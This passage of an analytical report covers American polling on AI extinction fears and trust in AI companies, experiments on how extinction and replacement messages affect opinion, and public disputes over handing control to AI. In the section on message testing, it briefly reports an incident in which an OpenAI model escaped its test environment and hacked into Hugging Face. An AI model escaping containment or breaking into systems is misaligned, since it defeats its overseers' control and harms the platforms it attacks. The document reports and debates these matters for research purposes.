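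Quinnipiac's newer figure, from September 2026, is higher. It found that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. A person can be very concerned about something they consider unlikely, so the higher figure doesn't mean that fear rose by 20 points in a year.

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026. The share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

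A more obvious explanation for the increase than extinction warnings or replacement rhetoric is that people's views of AI now follow their views of the government and the businesspeople close to it. Rutgers found that Democrats' confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, while Republicans' rose from 45% to 56%. Overall confidence stayed at about 46%. The warnings or rhetoric could have caused the increase only if they frightened liberals but not conservatives, which is possible because the two groups follow different media and Musk is a partisan figure.

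### Trust in AI companies and their leaders

Americans have little trust in the people who run AI companies, however pollsters ask about it. In the newest figures, from Pew in November 2026, 33% of adults had confidence in tech leaders, less than in any other group Pew asked about (Ludwig, 2026, *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*). In Quinnipiac's September poll, 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none.

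Anthropic (2026) found even less trust in its own industry in a survey it commissioned of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in late 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. As an AI developer, Anthropic has no obvious reason to exaggerate public distrust of the industry. Its figure is probably lower than Pew's and Quinnipiac's because letting a company decide for everyone takes more trust than having some confidence in its head.

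Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the latest in a yearly series with Bentley University, found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from a peak of 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. The drop was steepest among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%, and the share of that group with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. These questions cover every business that uses AI, not just the companies that build it.

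Young people also distrust individual AI executives. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, describes an August poll for CNBC of just over 1,000 adults aged 18 to 34. Asked whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI, 69% said they didn't trust Altman, 70% didn't trust Musk and 71% didn't trust Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Zuckerberg did slightly worse than the other two, although he isn't known for calling humanity a bootloader for AI. Even the most trusted of the nine executives, Microsoft's Satya Nadella, was trusted by only 35%.

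Many people have no opinion of particular AI developers because they hardly know them. When Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 4,655 people in December 2025, 79% had no view of Anthropic, 56% had none of xAI and 35% had none of OpenAI. People who have never heard of Anthropic can't have lost trust in it because of what its staff said about humanity's future. Among those who did have a view, more people disliked than liked each of the three companies. But 78% approved of Google, which also builds some of the most advanced AI. Working on superintelligence doesn't seem to ruin the reputation of a company that people already know for search and email.

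Pollsters ask people whether they distrust AI companies much more often than they ask why. The closest questions are about interests, honesty and openness. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 47% believed AI development was being led by people or organisations that don't represent their interests, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 5% thought the leaders represented their interests, and 76% said businesses weren't transparent enough about how they use AI. In Blue Rose's March figures, 67% distrusted leaders in government and technology who say that AI won't cause widespread job losses, and 56% distrusted them when they say its economic benefits will reach everyone.

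The polls suggest that people think AI executives are self-interested and aren't honest about it. An executive who talks cheerfully about humanity's successors might well confirm that suspicion. But none of these polls offered "they want to replace us" as a reason for distrust, so the answers can't show how many people distrust AI executives for that reason.

### Jobs, privacy and power compared with replacement

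In Anthropic's survey, more people worried about job loss than about AI "going rogue". Respondents marked the harms that concerned them on a list of 20. The most common choices were job loss (64%), "cognitive dependency", or becoming unable to think without AI (56%), and misinformation (52%). People also chose criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI going rogue.

Anthropic's summary gives no exact figure for AI going rogue, but it was not among the three harms that worried a majority, and every harm worried at least a quarter, so the figure must be between 25% and 50%. That is far below the 73% in Quinnipiac's poll who were concerned about human survival. Quinnipiac asked about the danger on its own, after a run of news about rogue AI agents, whereas Anthropic had included it in a long list nearly a year earlier. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned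 about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing harm.

Fear for jobs is also growing. Gallup found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Quinnipiac's figure rose from 56% to 70% between April 2025 and March 2026. In an October survey of more than 7,300 adults, even people who expected AI to make the country richer shared this fear (Berkowitz, 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*).

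Privacy and child safety were the only areas of AI in which majorities in Anthropic's survey (56% and 52%) wanted the government to play more than a minimal role. Concentration of power is harder to compare with the other fears, because pollsters tend to ask about it in terms of money. In Blue Rose's March presentation, 55% said that tech companies shouldn't be able to make unlimited profits from AI and should pay for the jobs it eliminates, while 24% would let them earn whatever the market allows.

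These fears overlap with the fear of replacement more than a reader would guess from the separate percentages. A worker who loses a job to AI has been replaced in a small way, and according to the theory of gradual disempowerment, people lose their influence over companies and governments because they lose their work. Teslo thinks most people sense this even if they have no name for it. That may be true, but people who fear unemployment may only be worried about their income. The polls don't distinguish between these two concerns, and none included a question about whether it would be acceptable for AI to take humanity's place.

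### What AI workers expect and what the public expects

Some of the gap between the AI industry and the public comes from different forecasts. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, compared the company's staff with US adults. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

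This helps to explain why talk of AI replacing humans sounds so different inside and outside the industry. The end of human work is a practical matter for someone who expects a machine to do most of their job within four years, but to most other workers it must sound like an extravagant prediction or a threat. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

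But Sacher and colleagues asked what will happen, not what should happen, so their results don't show that Anthropic's staff would welcome a world without work, let alone one without humans. Anthropic's staff may also differ from staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI.

### Why polls can't show that the talk lowered trust

The polls show that people dislike the futures that replacement rhetoric describes and distrust the companies building AI. They don't show that the rhetoric caused the distrust, because none of them compared people who had heard such remarks with people who hadn't.

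The timing doesn't clearly show an effect either. In 2021, before the public had ChatGPT, the Sentience Institute found that 69% of respondents believed sentient machines would be harmful to humans. That figure has since passed 82%, but most of the aversion already existed in 2021. In May 2023, the heads of three leading developers signed the statement on the risk of extinction, and over the next two years Gallup's measure of trust in businesses' use of AI slowly improved. If extinction warnings damaged trust, the damage was too small or too narrow to stop that improvement.

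Too much else has changed to isolate the effect of a few remarks. The share of Americans who have used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026, according to Rutgers, and the share who feel angry about AI rose from 19% to 30% over the same period. Jacy Reese Anthis, a Sentience Institute researcher, told Gault that the public mood has soured over low-quality AI content, data centres and job losses. Opinion can also improve while such talk continues. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found 46% favourable to AI and 45% unfavourable in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier.

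Navigator finished its interviews on 5 October, the day Musk wrote about the bootloader's "success condition", so its figures can't show how people reacted to that post. Pew's survey came a month later, but a single survey can't show a decline. Even a poll that asked people whether they had seen the post might not isolate its effect, because those who notice and remember Musk's remarks about humanity may be the ones who already distrusted him.

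## What experiments show about extinction and replacement messages

An experiment can separate the effect of a remark about humanity's future from everything else that shapes opinions of AI. Journalists often assume that such remarks have an effect. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), for example, criticises Sam Altman and Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, for bleak warnings about AI, and cites an NBC News poll in which only 26% of voters viewed the technology positively. The CEOs may be scaring people, as the headline says, but the poll can't show whether their warnings affected voters' views.

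Suppose researchers toss a coin for each of 2,000 people. Those who get heads read an AI executive's statement about the end of humanity, and those who get tails read something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because the coin toss doesn't depend on anyone's politics, job or opinion of Musk, the two groups will differ in these respects only by chance, and such differences shrink as the groups grow. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the statement caused the difference.

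### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Critics often say that extinction warnings distract from harm AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation or reproducing bias. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets this out as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future, has effects such as more hype and investment. The second is that these effects would draw attention away from present harms.

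Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of existential risk from AI draws the public's attention away from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Study 1 had 3,000 participants in the United States, Study 2 had 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain, and Study 3 had 4,800 in the United States.

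Participants saw five headlines with short opening passages about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that all the texts would have the same style. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how much they would matter.

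The table gives the effect of the catastrophe headlines, in points on the rating scale. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without the correction, three or four of them would look true by chance alone at the usual 5% threshold.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
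|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not measured | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made catastrophe seem slightly more possible. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one person in four moving up one step on the five-point scale. In Study 1, worry about immediate harms also rose, whereas it would have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms.

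The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the only result that supports the critics. It narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger Study 3. The p-value in Study 3 implies the true effect could be a fall of about 0.2 points, but probably not 0.4. Participants still considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had seen.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the finding but criticizes Hoes for describing existential risk as "sci-fi doom" when announcing it. That wording makes the result slightly more credible, since it doesn't suggest that Hoes was hoping to vindicate the warnings.

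But the experiments only tested whether individuals can worry about two things at once. Ministries, newspapers and funding bodies have fixed budgets, so more for one problem can mean less for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to political agendas, research funding, the choice of experts and regulators' attention. These effects are harder to test because researchers can't randomly assign parliaments to receive extinction warnings. The timing of investment doesn't settle the matter either. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the money and the resulting rush to build AI then caused the alarm.

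An extinction warning could also alarm people without winning much support for spending money on the danger. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction from any cause would have to be this century before preventing it should be society's highest priority. Half had first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million people, which made the stakes of extinction more obvious. Their median threshold was 9.5%, compared with 20% for the others. Yet the two groups gave almost the same answers when asked to divide resources between preventing extinction and problems such as healthcare and education.

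### A book event at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after.

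In two surveys, attendees were asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", if companies could proceed largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, or from 50% to 70% using each band's midpoint. This makes the change look bigger than it was, because 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

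People who knew less about the subject beforehand moved more:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

The event had no control group, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from Soares's arguments. Some people may have answered differently because they had just spent an hour in a room full of worried listeners, or because they could guess what the organisers hoped for. Forty people completed only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the figures overstate the effect. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the talk, which might have changed how much people thought they had known.

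The audience was unusual too. They had chosen to attend a talk about a book with "Everyone Dies" in the title. Their median estimate before the talk was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. 93% already agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards. Soares also had an interest in the result, because he co-wrote both the book and the study.

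The experts moved in the other direction by two people out of ten, which could easily be chance. Kestin and Soares suggest the experts may have been more persuaded by the counterarguments, such as the idea that models trained on human writing may be better at interpreting human values.

An earlier experiment, Field's (2025) *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly assigned AI researchers and engineers to read one of three warnings about technology or a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. Views shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 of the 111 participants continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. Experts may be hard to persuade, or the study may have missed a modest change, because groups that small would reveal only a very large effect.

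### Does human-like language make a difference?

Calling AI our child, heir or successor describes a machine in human terms. If such wording itself made AI seem more likely to take over, writers could reduce the effect by choosing different words.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human-like terms changes how people see it. They edited neutral articles about the language models behind chatbots and the recommendation systems that suggest films or products, making a human-like and a plainer version of each set. In one article, the human-like version described mystery about how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version described mystery about "the mechanisms behind them". Each of the 815 American participants read one packet of seven or eight pages and answered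 questions before and after.

The questions covered loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing, AI's overall effect on society, and whether users, developers or the AI itself should bear responsibility for harm. Hou and colleagues compared the results using Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that an effect is absent.

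The combined results for the two technologies favoured the hypothesis that wording made no difference on 12 of the 13 outcomes. The result for the remaining outcome, whether AI would match human teachers, was inconclusive. So reading a few pages that describe AI in human terms seems to have little immediate effect, including on whom people hold responsible. But articles that say a model "thinks" are much milder than replacement rhetoric. The experiment also can't show what years of such language might do.

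A fifth group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of real articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively, and the data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they had not. The group also had less confidence in safety testing, though the evidence for that change was much weaker (a factor of 37).

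The evidence on loss of control was inconclusive, which is surprising given that the packet was about catastrophe. There was modest evidence that the ranking of developers' responsibility didn't change. A warning can evidently make someone's view of AI more negative without making them blame its developers more.

Hou and colleagues analysed the Doomsday group only by comparing its answers before and after, so this analysis has some of the same weaknesses as the Harvard survey. To avoid repetition, they also asked different questions the second time about safety testing, loss of control and responsibility, so some of the apparent change, or lack of it, could come from the questions. The result on AI's effect on society is more reliable because that question stayed the same.

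### Which messages win support

Messages about extinction have done badly in campaigners' tests of which message works best. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages drawn at random from a list of 18, and asked each time which was the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk had the lowest average of the six themes. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk came fourth.

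This is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi, since a message can raise concern and still seem less compelling than one about children. Trippenbach and colleagues measured which messages people preferred, not whether the messages changed their views, so their test can't show that extinction warnings put people off. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to imagine exponential growth. Both explanations are plausible, but a simpler possibility is that people don't believe the warning, and a ranking can't show which explanation is right.

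The opinion research firm Engagious found signs of disbelief in focus groups in July and August 2026 (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to scripts. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

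For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious concluded that a real example made future catastrophe seem plausible, which the executives' warnings had not done.

That is a clue about trust, since people who distrust AI executives may distrust their warnings too. But Engagious did not assign the scripts at random, and the second round took place weeks later and differed in other ways, such as acknowledging that the risks sounded like science fiction. In the first round, participants supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they feared catastrophe, so the warnings may not have been needed to win that support.

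Blue Rose Research has tested political messages on a much larger scale. Between January 2025 and March 2026, it used survey experiments to measure how much each of more than 1,000 videos raised support for Democrats. Videos that combined AI with economic populism did better than those on other topics. In the firm's example, a script says AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years, then promises everyone who loses a job to AI a new one, with guaranteed healthcare and housing, paid for by corporations and billionaires.

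ITIF, which also criticised the firm's survey questions, objects that the 75% figure has "no credible empirical basis" and calls the exercise "optimizing disinformation". It is right about the number, since the script gives no source for the projection and mainstream economic estimates are far lower. Some people at AI companies do expect AI to be capable of most of their own work within a few years, but that is a forecast of what AI could do, not of how many jobs will disappear. Testing a false claim in a survey may do little harm, but broadcasting it because it tested well would be much worse.

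Even if the script works, fear of replacement may not be the reason, because viewers might have responded to the forecast, the attack on billionaires or the promise of a job. Support for a party is also a poor measure of trust in AI developers, because the script would work equally well if voters already distrusted them.

### The missing experiment

No known experiment has shown people statements that welcome or accept humanity's replacement and then measured their trust in AI developers or their support for safety measures. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) tested how AI news affected 1,491 Americans' trust in AI itself, but not their trust in the companies behind it. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026), a registered trial with 1,500 participants, comes closer. Its videos explain how technology can either replace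 workers or make them more productive, and its outcomes include support for AI regulation. However, the videos don't discuss the replacement of humanity, and Bottan and Preuss have not posted results.

In two American surveys by Coleman and colleagues, about two-thirds of people said that human extinction within 100 years would be bad, and about 7% said it would be good. Roughly a quarter said it would be neither, so an executive's calm acceptance of extinction might shock fewer people than its critics suppose.

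A suitable experiment would randomly assign people to read one of four short statements by the head of an AI company:

| Group | Statement | Most useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The company's plans, with nothing about humanity's future | Baseline for the other three |
| Extinction warning | AI could kill everyone, and the world must prevent it | With control: does raising the danger change trust? |
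| Acceptance | AI may replace humanity, and that would be all right | With the warning: does approval matter, or only the prospect? |
| Disavowal | AI should not replace humanity, and the company will not build it to do so | With control: does reassurance help, or does it raise suspicion? |

The speaker should be the same in all four messages, since readers might otherwise react to Musk or Altman instead of the message. Disavowals are easy to find. Gizmodo's *The CEOs Are No Longer Publicly Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* describes executives moving from "meet your replacement" to "meet your new coworker", and Altman's promise in May 2026 to build tools and "not entities to replace them" could be used as the disavowal almost unchanged.

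Researchers could measure trust with three questions from *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025): how far people trust AI companies, whether they think developers put safety before profit, and whether they think developers can control all their AI systems. The answers should be reported separately, because an extinction warning might convince people that developers can't control AI while making developers seem more honest, and an average would hide both changes. Separate questions should cover AI safety researchers, who might lose trust because of something an executive said, and specific rules such as compulsory reporting of dangerous incidents.

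The number of participants an experiment needs depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For example, researchers might want to detect a change of five percentage points when half the control group trusts AI developers. If each group has n people and a share p of them trust developers, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n), which measures how much the difference typically varies by chance.

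To keep the risk of a false alarm at 5%, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. So a true difference d must equal 2.8 standard errors, which gives:

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 7.84 / 0.05² = 1,568

Reliably detecting a five-point change would take about 1,570 people in each of four groups, or 6,280 in all. Hoes and Gilardi's largest study had 4,800 people. With four equal groups, it could have reliably detected a change of 5.7 points, but not quite a change of five.

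Assuming that 50% trust developers at the start is cautious, because answers vary most when opinion is evenly split. If only 24% trusted them at the start, as in Quinnipiac's September poll, about 1,050 people per group would be enough to detect a fall to 19%. But comparing three statements with the control raises the chance of a false alarm, and a strict correction for this increases the requirement from 1,570 to about 2,090 per group. Detecting a two-point change would take 9,800 per group even without the correction.

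The researchers should also question the same people again a few weeks later, and recruit enough at the start to allow for dropouts. A drop in trust that disappears within a month would matter little to AI developers, unless people kept hearing similar statements.

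## How replacement talk was received in public

Public disputes show how people respond to replacement rhetoric in ordinary life, and how the companies involved react. In three short disputes, the company either welcomed the attention or said little. In the autumn of 2026, a longer dispute over whether humanity should hand control to AI led the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to say publicly who they thought should be in charge.

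### A billboard, an old post and an interview

In late 2024, Artisan, a San Francisco start-up that sells an AI sales agent, put up billboards in the city with the slogan "Stop Hiring Humans". On another poster, the company promised that its agents "won't complain about work-life balance". Photographs of the posters spread online and angered many people. Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, who runs the company, told the news site SFGATE that the posters were "somewhat dystopian, but so is AI". He later said that he had wanted attention and didn't want anyone to stop hiring humans. Artisan was recruiting staff when it raised $25 million in April 2025.

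Although the slogan was about jobs rather than the survival of the species, it was replacement rhetoric because it presented people as obsolete. It probably did Artisan little harm, because the company sells to managers and had little need for anyone else's goodwill. The funding doesn't show that the billboards helped, since investors were eager to back all sorts of companies selling AI agents. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic has more to lose from the same anger, because lawmakers can restrict what it builds and towns can refuse to host its data centres.

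In a July 2026 article in The Nation, Émile Torres contrasted Sam Altman's newer promise of tools that do not replace people with his 2017 post "The Merge", which used the image of humanity as a bootloader. OpenAI does not seem to have answered the article directly. Around the same time, it was promising to build AI "in service of humanity" and to keep powerful systems "subject to human control".

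Altman's two statements conflict less than they seem to. In 2017 he proposed merging with machines as the way to avoid being a mere bootloader, and someone who still believed that could honestly promise tools that "augment" people. But a reader who first sees the old post in a hostile article is unlikely to realize this. Altman wrote it on his personal blog when few people outside the industry had heard of OpenAI, and nine years later a critic could use it as evidence of what he really wants.

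The third case began in November 2026, when Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, released an interview with Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team. According to Teslo, Lin calmly predicted that AI would leave nearly everyone permanently unemployable and dependent on government welfare. The interviewer pointed out that this would make people angry. Lin agreed and said that "people should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI". But he did not expect to face that anger, saying, "We live in a bubble. I won't meet those people."

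The interview went viral on X, and Teslo opened her essay of 28 November with it. She thought Lin's detachment might be indifference, but might also come from working in a small group of similar people who are racing to build something momentous and want to get it right. Anthropic is not known to have responded publicly.

Lin didn't say he welcomed mass unemployment, and telling people they should be angry was more candid than reassuring them. But viewers heard someone whose job is to make AI safer describe the harm AI would do to them, and then say he wouldn't meet the people it harmed. A viewer could easily have come away distrusting AI safety staff as much as the executives they work for, though we can't tell from the clip's popularity how many did.

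### Ball's attack on the "silent consensus"

The dispute about handing over control became more public on 22 October, when Dean Ball of OpenAI said in a lecture at Harvard that he despised the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably take over. "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson.

Ball said researchers largely agree that AI will exceed human abilities, which would make it better than people at running companies and governments. But he said those who expect this have misjudged how fast it will happen. He argued that if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is.

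Ball's objection is reasonable against anyone who thinks that more capable machines quickly put people out of work. But he was guessing what these people would have predicted, not citing a forecast that any of them had made. His objection also concerns speed, while the theory of gradual disempowerment allows for a slow loss of influence. Ball acknowledged that he could be wrong, and said that people might have to give up many of liberalism's "foundational tenets" if companies run entirely by AI begin to beat human competitors.

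He thought the industry lacked a positive vision of how institutions would work alongside AI. He suggested that people could use AI to become "not a transhuman, but a man expanded". He had written earlier in his newsletter that people would probably need to fuse with machines to keep their grasp on the world, so his alternative to the silent consensus may be closer to Altman's merge than it sounds.

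OpenAI published the lecture as an essay on its website on 18 November. Ball wrote that the views were his own, but the company had chosen to publish an attack on a belief widespread in its industry. He began with what some people were calling "Black October", a wave of serious security flaws that AI systems had found in the basic software of the internet, so readers learned of an AI emergency before they reached the argument about who should govern.

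### Teslo brings "handoverism" to a wider audience

A week before OpenAI published Ball's essay, Ruxandra Teslo criticised the same belief from outside the companies. Her essay of 11 November, "Handing over humanity", was partly about successionists, but she thought they were uncommon and said there was little she could say to them. She was more worried about people who have devoted their careers to humanity's survival but would call it a success if a benevolent AI took charge. Teslo had trouble finding a concrete account of how such a world would work. She cited *AI 2040*, a proposal by well-known members of the AI safety community, and a recent essay by Scott Alexander.

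Her main objection was about consent. She could not see what democracy would mean under such an AI, or when most of humanity would agree to the arrangement. She also doubted that the people building AI were especially good at predicting its effects on society, though she wanted outsiders to take their views seriously.

Her evidence was mostly what people told her, or what she overheard, during three weeks in San Francisco. It shows that some AI workers favour a handover and others are resigned to it, but not how many hold either view.

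The essay nonetheless gave opponents a memorable word, "handoverism". The venture capitalist Bill Gurley posted on the subject on 16 November, and Teslo spoke to the New York Times about it. According to her summary, reproduced in *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), she told the newspaper that for the first time the stated goal of a technology was to reduce human agency, and that some people building AI wanted an outside force to stop them because they felt unable to stop themselves. Another X user called "handoverism" a great term for what many AI builders think.

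The word "handoverist" can make a vague worry easier to discuss, but it can also group together people who disagree. It could refer to someone who would welcome a benevolent AI ruler, someone who only wants AI to make more medical decisions, or someone who expects a handover without wanting one, like the employee who told Teslo that rule by AI was not his preferred outcome. The dispute then became largely about which of these descriptions fit Dario Amodei.

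### Altman and Wang reject a handover

Altman was already arguing for human control before Ball's lecture. In September he told the United Nations Security Council that autonomous systems could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He repeated in early November that people should stay in charge (Free Press Journal, *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*). Later that month, at the New York Times' DealBook Summit, he called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea".

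Alexandr Wang, who leads AI work at Meta, used similar language after an Anthropic breakthrough on a famous mathematics problem made superintelligence seem closer. He wrote on X, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI."

The dates do not fully support the idea that these remarks were the industry giving in to public anger. Altman's warning at the UN came before Teslo's essay and the Lin interview, so neither can have caused it. It is more plausible that they influenced the choice of words. In September Altman spoke of decisions beyond human control, and by late November he and Wang were both rejecting a "handover" by name.

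### What Axios reported about Anthropic

On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for the news site Axios, that executives outside Anthropic objected to a belief she described as common within the company, that people should let superintelligent AI take over some of their decisions. Critics told her this would put people on a slippery slope to giving up free will. None had yet attacked Anthropic by name in public, but she wrote that their defences of human control were aimed at what some saw as Amodei's worldview.

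The article made claims of different strengths. People familiar with discussions at Anthropic told Mills that "a consensus has developed among some employees" that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, if it can do so safely. This claim is weaker than the headline, in which AI leaders clashed over "surrendering human free will". It also doesn't show how many employees hold the view, since "a consensus" among "some employees" could describe a group of any size. Ball told Mills that the view was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles and that some people there thought it was good. Ball probably knows those circles well, but he works for Anthropic's main rival.

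Mills also described a slide from several years earlier that had come to light in a lawsuit. It called the better world Anthropic hoped for a "utopia ruled by god in a box". This would reasonably alarm a reader who knows nothing else about Anthropic. But in AI safety, a "boxed" AI is one that its makers have cut off from the outside world so that it can't take control, so the slide described an AI that would rule while confined. The phrase could be a joke, a careless summary or a sincere hope that people could have a god's help without its power over them. We can't tell which from one line of an old presentation, or whether Amodei agreed with it.

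According to Mills, people who favour giving AI more authority often point to self-driving cars. They say people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. They add that if AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to let it do so would be irrational and perhaps wrong.

The argument works well for driving because nearly everyone agrees on what a good result is, and researchers can compare the number of deaths. Governments mostly decide questions on which people want different things, such as how much to tax the rich or whether to go to war. An AI might predict the effects of each policy better than any minister, but it couldn't work out from a count of deaths whose wishes should prevail. So someone can accept everything these people say about cars and still want elected humans to govern.

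### Amodei's earlier remarks

Besides unnamed sources, Mills relied on remarks Amodei had made over two years about AI taking over decisions. In his reply to her, he distinguished letting AI govern from letting it carry out particular tasks, and most of his earlier remarks were about tasks.

| Where and when | What Amodei said | How it fits his later line |
|---|---|---|
| "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay, 2024 | In one possible economy, AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people | Close to governing |
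| An interview, November 2024 | AI systems could lead research projects, and "they'll be ordering humans" | A task, but one with authority over people |
| New York Times, February 2026 | In "life-critical, safety-critical cases", people would want to turn decisions over to AI | Mostly tasks |
| CBS, February 2026 | Fully autonomous weapons may be needed to defend democracy if its enemies use them first | A task, but one that involves killing |

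The remark about the economy is the hardest to reconcile with his denial, because much of what governments do is decide who gets what. But he offered it as one possibility, and added that the AI's judgments might be "derived from human values". Mills also quoted him as saying there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if humans made worse decisions, which a committed supporter of a handover would be unlikely to say.

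Amodei's longer writing usually describes AI as power that people will hold. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and asked whether its institutions were mature enough to use it. He rejected the belief that doom is inevitable, calling it false and self-fulfilling. But he called the dangerous period ahead "inevitable", and people who want to stop AI development would object to that for much the same reason Ball objects to the silent consensus.

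### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered on X less than nine hours after Axios published the article. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said a constant theme of his essays was that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. He wrote that a society should not trade away its legitimacy or its right to govern itself in order to become safer or more efficient. He compared the idea of rule by AI to old arguments for autocracy. He argued that even if one ruler could decide faster than a parliament, that would not justify giving up self-government.

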